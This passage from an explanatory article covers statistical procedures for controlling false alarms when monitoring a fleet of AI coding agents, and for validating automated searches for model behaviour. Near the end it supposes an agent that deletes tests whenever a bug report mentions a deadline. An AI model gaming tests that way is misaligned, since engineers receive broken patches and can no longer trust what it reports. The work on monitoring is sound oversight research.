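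Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, replace the fixed weights with a budget. Their procedure, e-LORD, starts with a budget of α and uses a small fraction ω of the remaining budget S on each run. The threshold is 1/(ω × S × (R + 1)), and the budget then shrinks to (1 − ω) × S. The fraction rises a little after a run without an alarm and falls after an alarm. e-LOND is a special case in which the user fixes in advance how much of the budget each run uses.

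The next table compares the two thresholds on a stream with no alarms, for α = 10%. For e-LORD, it uses the settings that Zhang, Wei and colleagues chose for a dataset of about 10,000 observations. With these settings, ω starts at 0.0001 and soon doubles.

| Run number | e-LOND threshold | e-LORD threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million | 61,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | 370,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 24 trillion |

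e-LORD does much better for the length of stream it was set up for and much worse far beyond it, because its budget shrinks exponentially. Zhang, Wei and colleagues recommend a starting fraction in proportion to 1 divided by the expected number of tests. With a starting fraction of 0.00001, the threshold after 100,000 quiet runs would be about 3.7 million.

They call the exhaustion of the budget "α-death" and propose a version with a decaying memory, which limits the share of false alarms among recent alarms by giving old ones less weight. However, nothing refills the budget in this version either. With the same ω, its threshold equals e-LORD's on a stream without alarms and is never lower than e-LORD's after the same history of alarms. An operator who expects years of good behaviour would still have to restart the procedure from time to time.

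e-LORD also needs a stronger assumption than e-LOND. Each clean run's e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given all earlier decisions, not just on average. Retries can violate this. If odd files caused a false alarm on the first attempt at a bug report, the e-value for the next attempt will probably be high as well, so its expected value given that alarm is above 1.

### Getting more alarms from the same evidence

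The proof for e-LOND leaves some of the error allowance unused, because a clean run without an alarm takes up α × g_t × e_t of it but contributes no false alarm. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) uses this unused allowance in two ways, both valid under arbitrary dependence.

Donation e-LOND passes unused evidence from earlier runs to the current one. Each earlier run can donate at most one unit of its e-value, multiplied by its weight, and a run that has set off an alarm must keep enough evidence to justify that alarm.

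Closed e-LOND makes sure that the share of false alarms would be acceptable for every possible set of clean runs. The table shows both methods applied to the five runs from before.

| Run | e-value | e-LOND threshold | Donation threshold | Closed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 75 | 60 | 57 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 60 | 52 | 10 |
| 4 | 130 | 100 | 86 | 28.5 |
| 5 | 90 | 100 | 77 | 18.5 |

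Run 5 now sets off an alarm under both procedures. The closed threshold is low because runs 1, 2 and 4 have enough evidence against them to rule out most of the possible sets. The most demanding set left consists of runs 3 and 5. Run 5 is second in that set, so it gets a weight of 1/6 instead of 1/30. That weight alone would make the threshold 20, but the small amount of evidence against run 3 lowers it to 18.5.

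In a simulation with up to 3,000 tests, closed e-LOND took on the order of an hour to run, while the donation version finished within milliseconds. So only the donation version is practical for a fleet with 100,000 runs a day.

The company can catch still more misbehaviour if it allows late alarms. Fischer and colleagues' online e-BH procedure can raise an alarm on an earlier run once later alarms have relaxed the thresholds. In the example, it raises an alarm on run 1 after run 4 has finished, and on run 5 immediately, for a total of four alarms instead of two. A late alarm can't stop the agent, but an engineer can still withdraw the patch.

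Both research groups tested their procedures on the number of taxi passengers in New York in each half-hour from July 2014 to January 2015. The data include five marked periods of unusual demand, such as Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. In one group's test, with α = 10%, e-LORD raised 47 alarms, of which 4 were outside the marked periods, and e-LOND raised 33, of which 2 were outside. Xu and colleagues count only alarms inside the marked periods and report 8 for e-LOND, 16 for the donation version and 10 for the closed version. All three alternatives therefore improved on e-LOND on these data, but e-LOND raised 31 alarms inside the marked periods in one paper and 8 in the other, so the choice of settings evidently matters at least as much as the choice of procedure. Taxi demand is unusual for several days in the dataset, so these tests don't show how the procedures perform when one observation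 in 10,000 is bad.

### False findings in automated searches for model behaviour

The false discovery rate also matters to researchers who use one AI model to look for patterns in another's behaviour. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of the patterns these searches find are real. A pattern is a general tendency, such as writing longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English, so a few striking examples don't prove it.

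The researchers set five tasks. In two of them, a language model searched another model's text for patterns in the length of its recipes and its use of hedging words. The other three concerned image generators, for instance which colours of cat they favour and whether they draw too many right-handed people. After each search, the researchers tested each claimed pattern by sending the target model 100 new queries.

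They compared five existing ways of searching, none of which uses a statistical test. The simplest asks the target model about its own behaviour. Two others send queries from a fixed list of topics, either once or repeatedly. Adaptive red teaming looks for edge cases, and an investigator agent keeps a research log and chooses its next queries accordingly. The correction spends half of the queries on the search and the other half on testing what it found, then applies e-BH, which is the offline version of the procedure described above, with a 10% limit. These are the averages for the text tasks:

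| Search method | Estimated share of false findings | The same after correction | Confirmed findings per search | The same after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 93% | 1% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fixed topics, one query each | 70% | 2% | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Fixed topics, repeated queries | 63% | 2% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive red teaming | 45% | 0% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Investigator agent | 27% | 2% | 4.0 | 3.0 |

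On the image tasks, between 51% and 67% of the uncorrected findings were false. The correction lowered this to about 10% or less for four of the methods, but only to 19% for the method of asking the model. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the claimed patterns were too loosely worded to test properly. Across all tasks, the correction reduced the number of true findings by 36% on average, partly because it left only half as many queries for the search.

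e-BH also requires the researchers to set a maximum number of patterns in advance. If they allow for 200 and test only 50, the evidence required for each is four times higher than it needs to be. Madras and colleagues' own method, DISCO, uses the number of patterns actually tested. This would normally break the guarantee, because the search could keep adding patterns or stop depending on the evidence so far. DISCO therefore gives the model that chooses the next pattern only a coarse summary of the evidence, and it stops testing a pattern after three rounds or once its e-value reaches 50. It found 7.1 confirmed patterns per search on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks, compared with 4.4 and 4.1 for a similar method that fixes the maximum in advance. About 1% of its findings were false. Its guarantee after a search has a small additional chance of failing, which averaged about 3% in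 these experiments.

Accepting every pattern whose e-value exceeded 10, without correcting for the number of patterns, also produced only about 1% false findings on the real models. But this method exceeded the limit on false findings in a simulation where real patterns were scarce. Madras and colleagues explain that the correction matters more as the share of false hypotheses grows. In a fleet where one run in 10,000 is bad, that share is 99.99%.

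### From searches to runtime alarms

The company could apply e-BH every evening to all of that day's runs, and its guarantee would hold even if the runs depended on one another. With 100,000 runs and a 10% limit, nine bad runs would all get an alarm if each had an e-value of at least 111,000. In a search that tests 50 patterns, 10 of them real, each real pattern needs an e-value of only 50. The 36% loss in the experiments therefore can't be used to predict how many alarms a fleet would lose.

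The evidence is also harder to collect at runtime. A search can send the same target model as many new queries as needed, and DISCO's proof assumes that each answer depends only on its own query. An agent works on a particular bug report in a changing repository, and the monitor can observe each run only once. If 20 steps don't contain enough evidence, the monitor can't collect more by running them again. Engineers also can't check an alarm by repeating the situation 100 times, although they can usually examine what the agent did.

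Evidence from several runs can make up for this if the misbehaviour follows a pattern. Suppose the company suspects that its agent deletes tests whenever a bug report mentions a deadline. It can let a gambler carry the money from one such run to the next, with the null hypothesis that the agent works normally on all of them. Four runs that each multiply the money by 20 would turn one unit into 160,000, which is more than the 111,000 that a single run would need. The company must choose the pattern before it looks at the runs it bets on. It would learn that the agent misbehaves on this kind of report, but not which of the four patches is bad.
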